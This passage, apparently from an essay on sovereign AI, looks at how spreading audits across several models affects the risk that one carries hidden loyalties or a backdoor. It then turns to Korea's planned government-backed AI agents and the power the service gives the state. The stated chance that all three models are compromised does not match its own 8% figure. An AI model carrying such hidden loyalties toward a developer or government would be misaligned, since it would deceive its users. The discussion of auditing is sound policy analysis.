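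Using several models also spreads inspection more thinly. Suppose a ministry's audit team can keep the risk that a model is compromised at 5% when it examines one model, but only at 8% per model when it examines three. The chance that all three are compromised is then 0.84%, still far below the 5% risk of relying on one, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises to about 21%. The problem is worst for small countries with few experts, which could reduce it by auditing the same open-weight models together.

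### Sovereign for whom?

This section has so far treated the buyer as a state trying to protect itself, but its citizens may have different worries. A national model removes a foreign developer as a possible beneficiary of hidden loyalties and puts the citizens' own government in a much stronger position.

Korea is about to offer such models to everyone through a free public AI service, due to start on 15 December 2026. The Korea Times' *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle* (2026) describes agents from three consortia, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao. SK Telecom's will make phone calls for its users, KT's will help them deal with public services, and Kakao's trademark filing covers tax returns and bill payments. The government supplies computing power equal to 512 Nvidia B200s. IT之家 reports that at least half of each consortium's usage must go to its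 own Korean models and at least another 30% to models from other Korean companies, which leaves at most 20% for foreign ones.

Having three competing agents spreads control enough to limit the effect of a flaw in one company's model, but all three depend on the same government for money and chips. CNA's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* reports that the service will detect users' locations. President Lee Jae Myung, who wants public AI to keep Korean data out of foreign hands, has suggested paying people a "data dividend" for sharing records of how they use the service. There is no sign that the government intends to misuse any of this, but a later government would inherit both the records and the influence over all three suppliers.

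Citizens do have some protection. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage publish the weights of their contest models, so researchers outside Korea can test them for bias towards the government, though the public service may run different versions. People can also keep using foreign agents. A Korean dissident might reasonably trust an American model with questions about the Korean government and a Korean one with questions about American companies. They would lose that choice if the rules for the public service were extended to everyone.
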